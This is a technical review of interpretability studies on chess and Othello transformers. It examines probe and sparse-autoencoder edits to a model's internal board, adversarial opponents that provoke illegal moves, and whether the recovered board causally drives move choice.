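In their main experiment, Davis and colleagues made 498,058 edits on their 12-layer UCI model. They stopped each game at every fifth token from the 5th to the 35th, found the square that the model ranked first, and used the probe edit to remove the piece on it. Unlike Karvonen, they also removed kings, so some target boards could never occur in a game.

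They compared the probe edits with two kinds of control:

- A random edit adds a vector of random numbers, scaled to the same length as the probe edit.
- A patch adds the model's own activations from six tokens later in the same game, also scaled to that length.

The table gives the mean LMPM. The unedited score on the target board comes from a second set of edits made with the same procedure.

| Edit | Real board | Target board | Board six tokens later |
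|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.410 | not given |
| Probe | shown only as a graph | 0.888 | not given |
| Patch | 0.550 | not given | 0.620 |

Random edits hardly changed the LMPM on the real board. The model's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time after a random edit but only 0.05% of the time after a probe edit, so the size of the disturbance can't explain what probe edits do.

A random vector is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. A random edit therefore shifts the activations along the probe's direction, or any other direction the model uses, only about a twenty-eighth as far as an edit of the same size along that direction would. Outperforming a random vector shows that the probe's direction matters, but many directions unrelated to the missing piece might also have more effect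 than a random one.

The patch differs from the other controls because it comes from a real position. Davis and colleagues regard the residual stream as path independent, so a vector from later in the game should accurately describe the board at that point. They conclude that random vectors contain too little information, patches contain too much, and probe vectors fall in between.

The low scores for patches may result more from how the experiment applied them than from patching itself. Patching normally replaces one set of activations with another, but this experiment adds the later vector to the original at about half strength, so the model works from a mixture of two boards. Complete replacement after the last layer would reproduce the model's ordinary output for the later position, where nearly all its probability is on legal moves. The patch also comes from the other player's turn,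 because six tokens make up three single moves (unless a pawn promotes).

The score of 0.620 on the later board is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score on that board. The two patch scores add up to 1.17, so on average at least 17% of the probability must be on tokens that count as legal on both boards. Part of the 0.620 may therefore not depend on the patch.

### Layers and squares where edits fail

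The January 2026 preprint by Davis and colleagues also reports the results by layer, which the journal version leaves out. Edits to the embeddings or after layer 1 had very little effect. They began to work well at layer 3 and became less effective after layer 7, although the probe is most accurate at layers 7 and 8. Karvonen's single-layer tests also found that edits worked best at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate.

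Davis and colleagues explain that an early edit fails because the model hasn't yet encoded the information, and a late edit fails because the model has already used it. The decline after layer 7, like Karvonen's result for the last layer, is evidence against the idea that the edit directly lowers the output score of one starting square.

The preprint presents the layer results as a breakdown of the same 498,058 edits, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.05% figure. If even one edit in thirteen had been made at a layer where edits have almost no effect, the model's first choice would have survived in several percent of cases. Probably either the layer results come from separate runs or the headline figures leave out the weak layers.

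A second breakdown covers about 286,000 edits that removed black pieces. The edits worked consistently well for most pieces and squares, but removing a black queen from White's back row worked badly, and the worst square was a1. Having more test cases didn't make a square easier. For instance, removing a black bishop from b7 worked much worse than removing one from b6, which had far fewer cases.

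Davis and colleagues suspect a connection with promotion, because black pawns promote on that row and the model has trouble predicting promotion letters. But the edits all fall within the first 18 single moves, when very few pawns have promoted. A black queen on a1 at that stage has usually just captured a rook. The probe may be a likelier cause, since its training data came from the last five tokens of each game. Many of the a1 queens in that data would have been newly promoted in endgames, so the probe's vector could include features of endgames that don't fit an opening. Training a probe on earlier positions would test this.

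### Swapping black pawns in the Scandinavian Defence

An edit can also move pieces. In the Scandinavian Defence, White opens with e2e4 and Black replies d7d5, which lets White's pawn on e4 capture the pawn on d5. The UCI model gives this capture a probability of 75.8%.

Davis and colleagues edited the activations to make the model act as if Black had replied e7e5. On that board, a black pawn stands directly in front of White's pawn on e4, which has nothing to capture and no legal move. The two boards differ on four squares:

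| Square | Real board | Target board | Term in the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| d7 | empty | black pawn | $+W_{d7}[p]$ |
| e5 | empty | black pawn | $+W_{e5}[p]$ |
| d5 | black pawn | empty | $-W_{d5}[p]$ |
| e7 | black pawn | empty | $-W_{e7}[p]$ |

Here $W_{d7}[p]$ is the probe's vector for a black pawn on d7, and so on. The edit adds up the four terms:

$$u = W_{d7}[p] + W_{e5}[p] - W_{d5}[p] - W_{e7}[p].$$

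After the edit, the model gives 76% of the probability to moving the pawn on d2 and almost none to moving the one on e4. The edit contains no vector for a white piece, so it doesn't directly remove White's pawn on e4. The model stops moving that pawn because of a change to Black's pawns. This is better evidence of an internal board than deleting the e4 pawn would be, since an edit made from white-pawn vectors might simply suppress that pawn's moves.

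The scaling rule fixes the total length of an edit, so several changes made together have to share it. If the four vectors are equally long and perpendicular, each is half as long as their sum. A combined edit may therefore need a higher $\eta$ than a single deletion. Lee and colleagues avoid this by giving each change its own strength.

The example leaves some room for doubt because every starting square that is legal on the target board is also legal on the real one. The choice of starting square therefore can't show that the model predicts a move possible only after the swap. The edited model's output also strongly favours the d2 pawn after e2e4 e7e5, which is a little odd because most players bring out the knight with g1f3.

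The real prefix e2e4 e7e5 leads to the target board, so a researcher can check the edit directly by running the unedited model on that prefix and comparing its probabilities with the edited model's. If the two agree, the edit has changed what the model computes about the position, but if they agree only about e4, the edit has made one move unattractive and disturbed the rest. Davis and colleagues don't report this comparison, but anyone repeating the experiment could add it with little extra work.

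### What sparse autoencoders recover from chess activations

A linear probe needs labels, so it can only find what the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have this limit. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength for this input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, so most of the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers hope that the remaining features correspond to separate facts, such as a knight on f3. If they did, each $d_i$ would be a natural vector for editing.

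Karvonen and colleagues tested this on the 8-layer PGN model, where they could check the features against the true board. They trained more than 500 SAEs on activations after layer 6, using 300 million tokens and either 4,096 or 8,192 features. They judged them by two scores. Board reconstruction, described earlier, combines all the features that reliably indicate a piece on a square. Coverage looks for the best single feature for each fact:

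$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(f_i > t;\ g),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of facts and $t$ is the threshold, relative to the feature's maximum, above which a feature counts as active. For the positions of the pieces, the best results were:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
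| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 arises because many features represent groups of pieces. Suppose one feature is active exactly when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. Its precision for "knight on f3" is 1, but if half of all knights on f3 appear without that pawn, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Other features can detect the remaining knights, so the features together reconstruct the board much better than any single one could.

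SAEs did worse still on many facts that follow from the position.

| Fact | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En passant is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
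| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The coverage of 0.54 for giving check is hardly better than the 0.52 from an untrained network. A feature that is active nearly all the time can score this high if the fact is common enough. But the SAEs found a good feature for en passant in the trained network and not in the untrained one.

The two sizes of SAE looked equally good by the usual measures (how few features are active and how well the model runs on the reconstructed activations). Only the board-based scores showed that the larger SAEs were better. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies this lesson to Maia-2, a chess model that imitates human players of different strengths. The paper selects SAEs by how well their features match 93 labelled chess facts, because good reconstruction alone doesn't show that the features capture anything about chess.

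### Editing with sparse autoencoders

Davis and colleagues trained one SAE with 12,288 features for each layer of their UCI model, and derived editing vectors from the features in two ways. In the first, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's features and used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a residual-stream vector. In the second, they took the average features of positions with a piece on a given square and subtracted the average features of positions without it.

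The first kind of probe was less accurate than an ordinary one. Through layer 5, it classified at most 78% of squares correctly, no better than a probe on the token and position embeddings. Its accuracy peaked at 88% at layer 10.

The edits failed much more clearly. Over 403,848 edits, the LMPM on the target board was about 41% with either method, and the unedited model also scores 41.0% on that board. The figure therefore doesn't show that SAE edits work about half as well as ordinary probe edits. The rest of the unedited model's probability is mostly on moves by the deleted piece, as in Karvonen's deletion experiment, where the baseline was about the same.

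Measured from that baseline, the ordinary probe edits gained 48 of a possible 59 percentage points, and the SAE edits gained almost nothing. Davis and colleagues report that the SAE gains are statistically significant ($p = 7 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6 \times 10^{-19}$), but in samples this large even tiny differences are significant. If the two methods and the control had equal numbers of edits and equally spread scores, these p-values would correspond to gains of about 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points.

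The article's abstract reports an "88% success rate" for ordinary probes, but this figure is the average probability on legal tokens, not the share of edits that succeeded. The same average could arise if every edit put 88.8% of the probability on legal tokens, or if most edits worked perfectly and a few failed completely. The standard deviation of 0.19 rules out both extremes. Together, the average and standard deviation guarantee only that at least about four edits in five leave more than half of the probability on legal tokens. The true share is probably higher, and counting it directly would be easy.

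Davis and colleagues think SAEs fail here because nothing in their training makes the features match chess concepts, and they doubt that lost information is the main reason. But these SAEs use only about 14 active features per vector, while a board early in the game holds around 30 pieces. Each feature would have to represent several pieces at once, which makes it hard to remove one piece without affecting the others. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction also raised the model's loss by 0.25 on average, or its perplexity by about 28%, so the SAEs did lose information that the model uses.

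Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation either, because ordinary probe edits already work well at layer 3. The probe there gets 90% of squares right, only slightly more than the best SAE probe. Davis and colleagues also chose the strength of 0.5 for ordinary probes and report no separate search for SAE vectors. They selected the size of their SAEs by reconstruction quality and related measures, which Karvonen and colleagues had found to be a poor guide, rather than by whether the features matched the board.

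The result is good evidence against these SAEs as editing tools, but weaker evidence against the method in general. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering general language models. But for removing a known piece from a known square, the linear probe is far more effective and takes less compute, and its labels need no manual annotation.

### A placebo for a related concept

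Comparing a probe edit with random vectors cannot rule out that the edit works by disturbing something related to the piece, such as the pawn structure around it or the general stage of the game. Ruling this out requires a control edit along a direction that also represents something in the model.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study, tested a direction for pins in a chess transformer that receives the board itself instead of a list of moves. Editing along this direction changed the model's evaluation of positions. However, an edit of the same size along a placebo direction, for the broader concept of a king standing in line with a rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The change in evaluation therefore did not by itself confirm that the model uses the pin direction. A comparison with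 random vectors alone would not have revealed this problem.

For piece deletion, the probe already supplies suitable placebos. To test an edit that removes the bishop from f1, a researcher could subtract three other vectors of the same length:

- "my knight on f1", which has the right square but the wrong piece;
- "my bishop on c1", which has the right piece but the wrong square;
- "my pawn on g2", which stands for a real piece beside the bishop.

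Each placebo should be scored on the board without the f1 bishop. If the model represents that bishop separately, only the matching vector should make the model stop moving the bishop and start treating f1 as empty. The first placebo might have a partial effect, because the vectors for a bishop and a knight on f1 may share a component for "my piece on f1". The second and third should have little effect on the bishop's moves.

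## Does the model choose legal moves by using this board?

Deleting a piece from a chess model's activations changes the model's moves, which suggests that the model uses the board the probe reads. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026), however, Balogh and Jelasity argue that in most of their models, the board a probe recovers has no causal role in predicting the next move. They played against the models and tried to provoke illegal moves, rather than editing activations.

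### Soundness and the legal-move rate

A model is sound if it never chooses an illegal move after any legal prefix. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after the prefix $s$, and $m(s)$ is the move that the model chooses, soundness requires

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal prefix } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing.$$

The condition on the right excludes finished games. A single illegal move disproves soundness. A sound model may ignore many legal moves, as human players do. Balogh and Jelasity don't require the model to allow every legal move, because theoretical results show that this can't be learned from examples alone, even for fairly simple formal languages.

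The legal-move rate is an average over positions from ordinary games, so it can be close to 100% for a model that is far from sound. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column probability 1/7 makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

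Legal moves are much harder to guess in chess. In the opening used earlier, White has 36 legal moves after h7h6, out of 1,968 possible UCI moves, and the set of legal moves changes with every move. A high legal-move rate therefore requires a lot of information about the position, but the model may have that information only for the kinds of position that occur in its training games.

### Five opponents that play only legal moves

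Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models by combining six sets of games with four training objectives. Three sets contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and the others are the Millionbase, Stockfish and Lichess games described earlier. The objectives are:

- ordinary next-token prediction;
- a distribution objective, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all squares with a movable piece, and then evenly over the legal destinations of the chosen piece;
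- next-token prediction, with a board probe trained jointly with the model;
- the distribution objective, also with a joint probe.

The distribution objective trains the model on the rules much more directly than the games do. On the first move, ten of White's pieces can move, so the target is 10% for each of their squares, whichever move the player made.

Each test game starts with ten moves from the model's training data. An opponent then plays only legal moves as White, while the model plays Black and always picks its most probable token. The opponent wins if the model makes an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that isn't over. Each model played 1,000 games against each of five opponents.

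| Opponent | How it chooses White's move |
|---|---|
| Illegal-reply | the move after which some illegal reply has the highest probability |
| Probe-error | the move after which the probe's loss is highest |
| Least-likely | the legal move that the model considers least probable |
| Random | any legal move |
| Favourite | the legal move that the model considers most probable |

The first two opponents score each candidate move $a$ by

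$$f_{\text{illegal}}(a) = \max_{b \,\notin\, W(sa)} M(b \mid sa), \qquad f_{\text{probe}}(a) = \mathcal{L}_B(sa),$$

where $sa$ is the prefix followed by the candidate move, $M(b \mid sa)$ is the model's probability for the reply $b$, and $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the probe's loss on the resulting board.

Suppose it is White's turn after h7h6. Both opponents try all 36 legal moves. The next table shows three of these moves, with invented numbers.

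| White's candidate | Most probable illegal reply | Its probability | Probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1b5 | e8g8, castling through two pieces | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| d4e5 | e5d4, with the pawn that White has just captured | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| c1h6 | h6h5, with the pawn that White has just captured | 0.004 | 1.4 |

If these were the highest values, the illegal-reply opponent would play d4e5 and the probe-error opponent would play c1h6. Playing c1h6 loses a bishop for a pawn, but neither opponent selects moves to win the game. After d4e5, the model would probably play a legal move such as c6e5, since the illegal reply has a probability of only 2%. The opponent would then repeat the search in the new position, succeeding once the model's first choice is an illegal move.

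### How often the models fail

None of the 24 models is sound. The table gives the share of games in which models trained on ordinary next-token prediction failed.

| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Illegal-reply | Probe-error | Least-likely | Random | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 99.6% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 41.9% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 77.9% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 40.8% |
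| 10 million random | 99.86% | 97.2% | 54.1% | 51.6% | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | about 39% | about 6% | about 7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |
| 16 million Lichess, after 60 random moves | | 86.4% | 24.5% | 37.4% | 49.5% | 35.1% |

The model trained on 10 million random games and the Lichess model have almost the same legal-move rate, but the illegal-reply opponent beats the random-game model in 97% of games and the Lichess model in about 39%. Most of the Lichess model's advantage disappears when the game opens with 60 random moves instead of ten familiar ones. Balogh and Jelasity attribute its apparent soundness to a strong tendency to reach familiar positions, since predicting good moves tends to lead the game into the kinds of position seen in training.

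The Lichess model may also do better because its games are shorter. Against the random opponent, they last 50 single moves on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games. A model that imitates human players probably checkmates a random opponent quickly, which leaves it fewer chances to make an illegal move.

The Lichess model trained with the distribution objective has the highest legal-move rate, 99.98%, but it fails in 91.4% of games against the random opponent, far more often than the ordinary Lichess model. Its games last an average of 132 single moves after the opening, because its training treats all legal moves alike and so doesn't favor moves that finish the game. Many games therefore reach the 150-move training limit, where this model, like many of the others, breaks down.

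Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse at 150 moves as evidence that the models have no abstract board representation independent of game length. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in its input, and the vectors for places beyond about 300 tokens, the length of a 150-move game, received no useful training. Adding an untrained vector to every new token could disrupt the model even if it had tracked the board perfectly until then. Balogh and Jelasity also trained models with the LLaMA design, which encodes token position differently. Some of these could make legal moves beyond move 150, though less reliably than before it.

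### Illegal moves and false endings

The failure rates combine illegal moves with false predictions that the game is over. The next table separates the two for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. The "neither" column shows the part of the total that the published breakdown doesn't account for.

| Opponent | All failures | Illegal move | False ending | Neither | Average length in single moves |
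|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 52 |
| Probe-error | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 44 |
| Least-likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 97 |
| Random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 107 |
| Favourite | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 47 |

About half of the illegal-reply opponent's successes against this model are false endings. These are real mistakes, because every game in the random training sets ends according to the rules. To predict the end correctly, the model has to recognize positions such as checkmate, and it can predict a false ending if it misses a single legal escape.

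False endings are weaker evidence against models trained on human games. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns after a blunder, so a model that imitates them should sometimes predict the end of an unfinished game. Against the favourite opponent, the ordinary Lichess model failed by predicting a false ending in 21.2% of games and by making an illegal move in only 3.0%. Balogh and Jelasity report that illegal moves are the main failure in most other pairings.

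The unexplained failures are most common where the games are longest, so they are probably the ones after move 150. If so, the probe-error opponent is more effective than it appears from its total. Excluding the unexplained failures, it beats the model in 51.6% of games, compared with 25.7% for the random opponent.

### The case against a causal role

Balogh and Jelasity's first argument is that attacking the probe is a poor way to make the model play illegal moves. If the model chose its moves from the probe's board, positions where the probe is wrong should lead to illegal moves. The probe-error opponent finds positions where the probe makes many more mistakes than usual, but it beats the ordinary Lichess model in only about 6% of games, fewer than the random opponent does.

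By contrast, in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, the probe-error opponent provoked illegal moves in more games than the random opponent did. These models therefore tend to make more illegal moves in positions where the probe makes errors. This is only a correlation, because unfamiliar positions could cause both. In the model trained on 10 million random games, the least-likely opponent provoked even more illegal moves than the probe-error opponent, even though it ignores the probe.

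Training a probe jointly with the model raises the probe's accuracy to almost 100% but barely helps the model play legal moves. The illegal-reply opponent still beats the Lichess next-token model in about 35% of games, down from 39%. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the rate rises slightly, from 97.2% to 97.6%. A model can evidently keep an accurate board in its last layer without playing more legal moves.

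Joint training did help the Lichess model in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random moves, its failure rate fell from 86.4% to 79.7% against the illegal-reply opponent and from 49.5% to 34.3% against the random one. It also fell against the other three opponents. The largest of these differences are far too big to come from chance in 1,000 games, but each comes from a single pair of models, so they could partly reflect variation between training runs.

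Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the probe-error opponent would be legal on the board that the probe reads. If the model applied the rules correctly to that board, all of these moves should be legal there. For the ordinary Lichess model, the paper reports a figure of 19.3%, but defines it in two opposite ways. The table's caption defines it as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board, while the text defines it as the share that are illegal there too.

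The caption's definition is almost certainly right. A jointly trained probe is nearly perfect, so a move that is illegal on the real board should nearly always be illegal on the probe's board too. The figure for the Lichess model with a joint probe is 2.3%, which fits the caption's definition but not the text's. Also, only the caption's definition supports the paper's conclusion.

About 81% of the ordinary Lichess model's illegal moves therefore break the rules on both boards, and a misread board can't explain them if the probe's reading matches what the model uses. The other 19% may be more than coincidence, because this probe gets only about two squares wrong per board on ordinary test games, and two wrong squares would make only a few of the more than 1,900 illegal UCI moves legal. A useful baseline would be the share of other illegal moves that the same probe errors make legal. The share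 of a model's illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board varies widely between models and reaches 57.5% for one trained on Millionbase games, so the evidence against a causal role is much weaker for some models than for others.

A further comparison measures the overlap between the legal moves and the moves the model gives at least 1% probability. The overlap is lower for models trained on human games, and in models with a joint probe, the probe's board agrees with the true legal moves far better than the model's output does. But a model that knows the board perfectly can still have a low overlap. In the position after h7h6, a model that gave at least 1% to eight of the 36 legal moves, and to no illegal ones, would have an overlap of 8/36, or 22%.

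### Gradients at the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity compare two gradients at the last layer's vector. One is the direction in which a small change to the vector would increase the next-token loss fastest, and the other is the direction that would increase the probe's loss fastest. If the model's predictions depended on the probe's board, one might expect the two directions to overlap. Across the 24 models, their average cosine similarity is at most 0.034, so they are almost perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that predicting the next token and decoding the board rely on independent parts of the vector.

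As with the random edits described earlier, however, unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude. Their positive and negative values would mostly cancel when averaged over many positions, so an average of 0.034 may reflect a real but very small overlap. The gradients therefore show no substantial alignment between the probe and the prediction at the last layer.

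Results from the last layer don't show that earlier layers ignore the board. After the last layer, the model only converts its vector into token scores, so it must have computed which pieces can move by then. If a middle layer used the board to compute that the bishop on f1 could move, the last layer would need to hold only that result. Karvonen's edits had almost no effect after the last layer but worked well in the middle of the same network, so a test limited to the last layer would have missed the board they changed.

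The next-token loss is also mostly about which legal move the player chose. Suppose the model gives 60% to the starting square f1, 39% to other legal squares and 1% to illegal ones, and the player does move the bishop from f1. The gradient with respect to the token scores is the predicted probability minus the correct one:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = P_v - y_v,$$

where $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 for f1 and 0 for every other token. Of the 40 percentage points that training tries to move to f1, 39 come from legal squares and one from illegal squares. The gradient contains little information about legality, even if the model used the board to keep the illegal squares at 1%. This objection doesn't apply to the distribution objective, which rewards the model for including all legal moves. But the gradients of those models come from the last layer too.

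The direction of the probe's gradient is hard to interpret for another reason in the most accurate joint probes. Their loss is almost zero, so the gradient is very small and depends on whichever few squares the probe is slightly uncertain about. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it doesn't show how small the gradient is.

### A correct board with an illegal move

A model could represent the board correctly and still make an illegal move by misapplying the rules. Balogh and Jelasity divide the failures into seven types and note that only two, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly come from a wrong board. The most common failures in all their models include choosing a piece that has no legal move, for example because it can't stop a check, and making moves such as jumping over another piece. These can come from a wrong board, a poorly learned rule, or both.

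The model that Marosi and Antal never trained on replies to check shows that a model can lack a rule and otherwise play well. When only legal replies to a check were considered, its top choice matched the player's move in 63.6% of positions, compared with 67.6% for a fully trained model and 30.4% by chance. It could therefore judge legal replies almost as well as the fully trained model, although it often failed to rule out illegal ones.

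When Marosi and Antal then trained it on replies to check, the total probability it assigned to moves that ignored the check fell from 48% to 14% within eight training steps. So few steps are very unlikely to have taught the model to track the pieces from scratch. More likely, it already represented most of what it needed and had to learn to use it when in check. Illegal moves are therefore weaker evidence that a model doesn't represent the board. But the result also suggests that a model doesn't automatically use its representation of the position in situations that its training left out.

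### Different routes to the same board

Vafa and colleagues test whether a model's predictions are consistent across whole sequences of moves. In their compression test, they take two different openings that lead to the same board, sample 30 continuations from the model after one opening, and check that every move in them also has a probability above 1% after the other. The pair fails if any move does not. In their distinction tests, they take openings that lead to different boards and check whether the model's predictions reflect which continuations are legal on one board but not on the other.

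They applied these tests to the two Othello models trained by Li and colleagues. They also let each model play out games while replacing some of its moves with random legal ones, which they call detours. A game counts as valid only if the model makes no illegal moves.

| Othello model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
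|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The compression score of zero partly reflects how strict the test is for a model of human play. Earlier moves can show how strong the players are, so a good predictor might give a weak move a 2% probability after one opening and 0.5% after another that leads to the same board. The test would count this as a failure because its threshold is 1%. Balogh and Jelasity designed their attacks to avoid such a threshold by testing whether the model's first choice is illegal.

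Sensitivity to the players' strength can't explain the results with detours. If an Othello game lasts about 60 moves, a 1% chance of a detour at each move affects about 45% of games. The championship model failed in 34% of all games, so a single unexpected legal move was usually enough to make it fail later. But this model learned from far fewer games than the chess models did. The Lichess model is much more robust, since it survived about half its games against a random opponent even after an opening of 60 random moves.

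Vafa and colleagues also found that a model's predictions can be inconsistent even when a probe is accurate and the model's next moves are almost always valid. They trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as "north" and "east". A linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and almost all the model's next turns were possible. But its compression score, which measures whether it treats two routes to the same place alike, was only 0.50. The score was 1.00 when the test looked only one turn ahead, so the inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

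### Many local rules

Models that use a board may still fail because they rely on many local rules instead of one general procedure. The best evidence comes from Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found in earlier work, that follows such a rule. If a disc has just been played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

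Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically in the Othello-GPT model trained on random games. For each neuron in the model's MLPs, they trained a small decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from 320 facts about the contents of each square, the last move, and which discs it flipped. Each tree could test at most four facts before making a prediction. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

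Under a typical rule, a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal is "yours", and the one after that is "mine". These conditions make a move to the empty square legal. To test whether the neurons have this function, Singh and colleagues set all the neurons matching one such pattern to zero, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where a different pattern did.

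| Effect on the legal square | Pattern matches the neurons | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

The neurons matter more for the patterns their trees describe. But in about 71% of the matching cases the square kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the model must have other ways of finding the move. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion and note that other researchers have found mechanisms in the model that don't follow such rules.

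Local rules and an internal board are compatible explanations. The rules in layer 5 take the contents of squares as input, and trees trained on the board read by linear probes performed about as well as trees trained on the true board. A neuron that promotes a move based on the contents of three squares is using a small part of the board. Singh and colleagues describe a two-step process in which the early layers compute the board and layers 5 and 6 use it to find the legal moves.

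Such a model would be reliable where its rules were well trained and unreliable where a rare combination of pieces had no rule or several conflicting ones. Attacks on chess models reveal this pattern, although the evidence for individual rules comes only from Othello. Chess may also need more complicated rules than Othello, because whether a knight can move can depend on a king and a bishop at opposite ends of a diagonal and on every square between them.

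Even the Othello model trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves, although its first choice is almost never illegal. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability of illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. It also finds that linear probes on the activations can distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule an illegal move breaks, but it leaves open whether the model uses this information to choose its moves.

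*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a definition of a world model that allows for such mixed cases. If a network meets the definition only approximately, the world model explains only part of its behaviour, and the rest may come from heuristics. The paper's example is Othello-GPT, which has an internal board but also relies on brittle heuristics. Yuan and Søgaard's results also support the claim that such networks learn a board, but don't show how much of their play depends on it.

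### What the edits leave open

The edits are stronger evidence for causal use than Balogh and Jelasity's paper offers against it, because they show how changing the board in the middle layers affects the moves. However, the two studies used different models, and neither ran the other's test. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model learned from the same collection of games as Karvonen's, but in UCI notation and with a different network.

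A successful edit doesn't prove that the model uses the board to choose every move. In Karvonen's 16-layer model, 8.0% of moves were still illegal on the target board, and in the experiment by Davis and colleagues, about 11% of the probability stayed on illegal tokens. Some of this is probably due to imprecise edits, but some may come from parts of the network that don't use the board. For example, the model could assign Bb5 a high probability because it is common in similar openings, and use the board only to check that a bishop is still on f1. Deleting the bishop would then stop the move, even though the board wasn't the reason for its high probability.

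The edits also cover only fairly ordinary positions. Davis and colleagues edited only the first 35 tokens of human games, and Karvonen only White's first 30 moves. Balogh and Jelasity's models fail most often after random openings and against opponents that search for weak points. A model could use its board in ordinary positions and rely on heuristics in unfamiliar ones, or it could use the board in both but compute it inaccurately in unfamiliar ones.

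Researchers could distinguish these possibilities in the positions where the illegal-reply opponent succeeds. They would train a probe on the middle layers of the Lichess model, which Balogh and Jelasity have made public, and check whether the illegal move is legal on the probe's board. If it is, they could correct the wrong squares with an edit and see whether the model switches to a legal move. A switch would mean that the model had used a wrong board, provided that an equally strong edit to an unrelated square didn't have the same effect. If the probe's board is already correct, the fault more likely lies in how the model applies the rules, or in a part of the network that chose the move without using the board.
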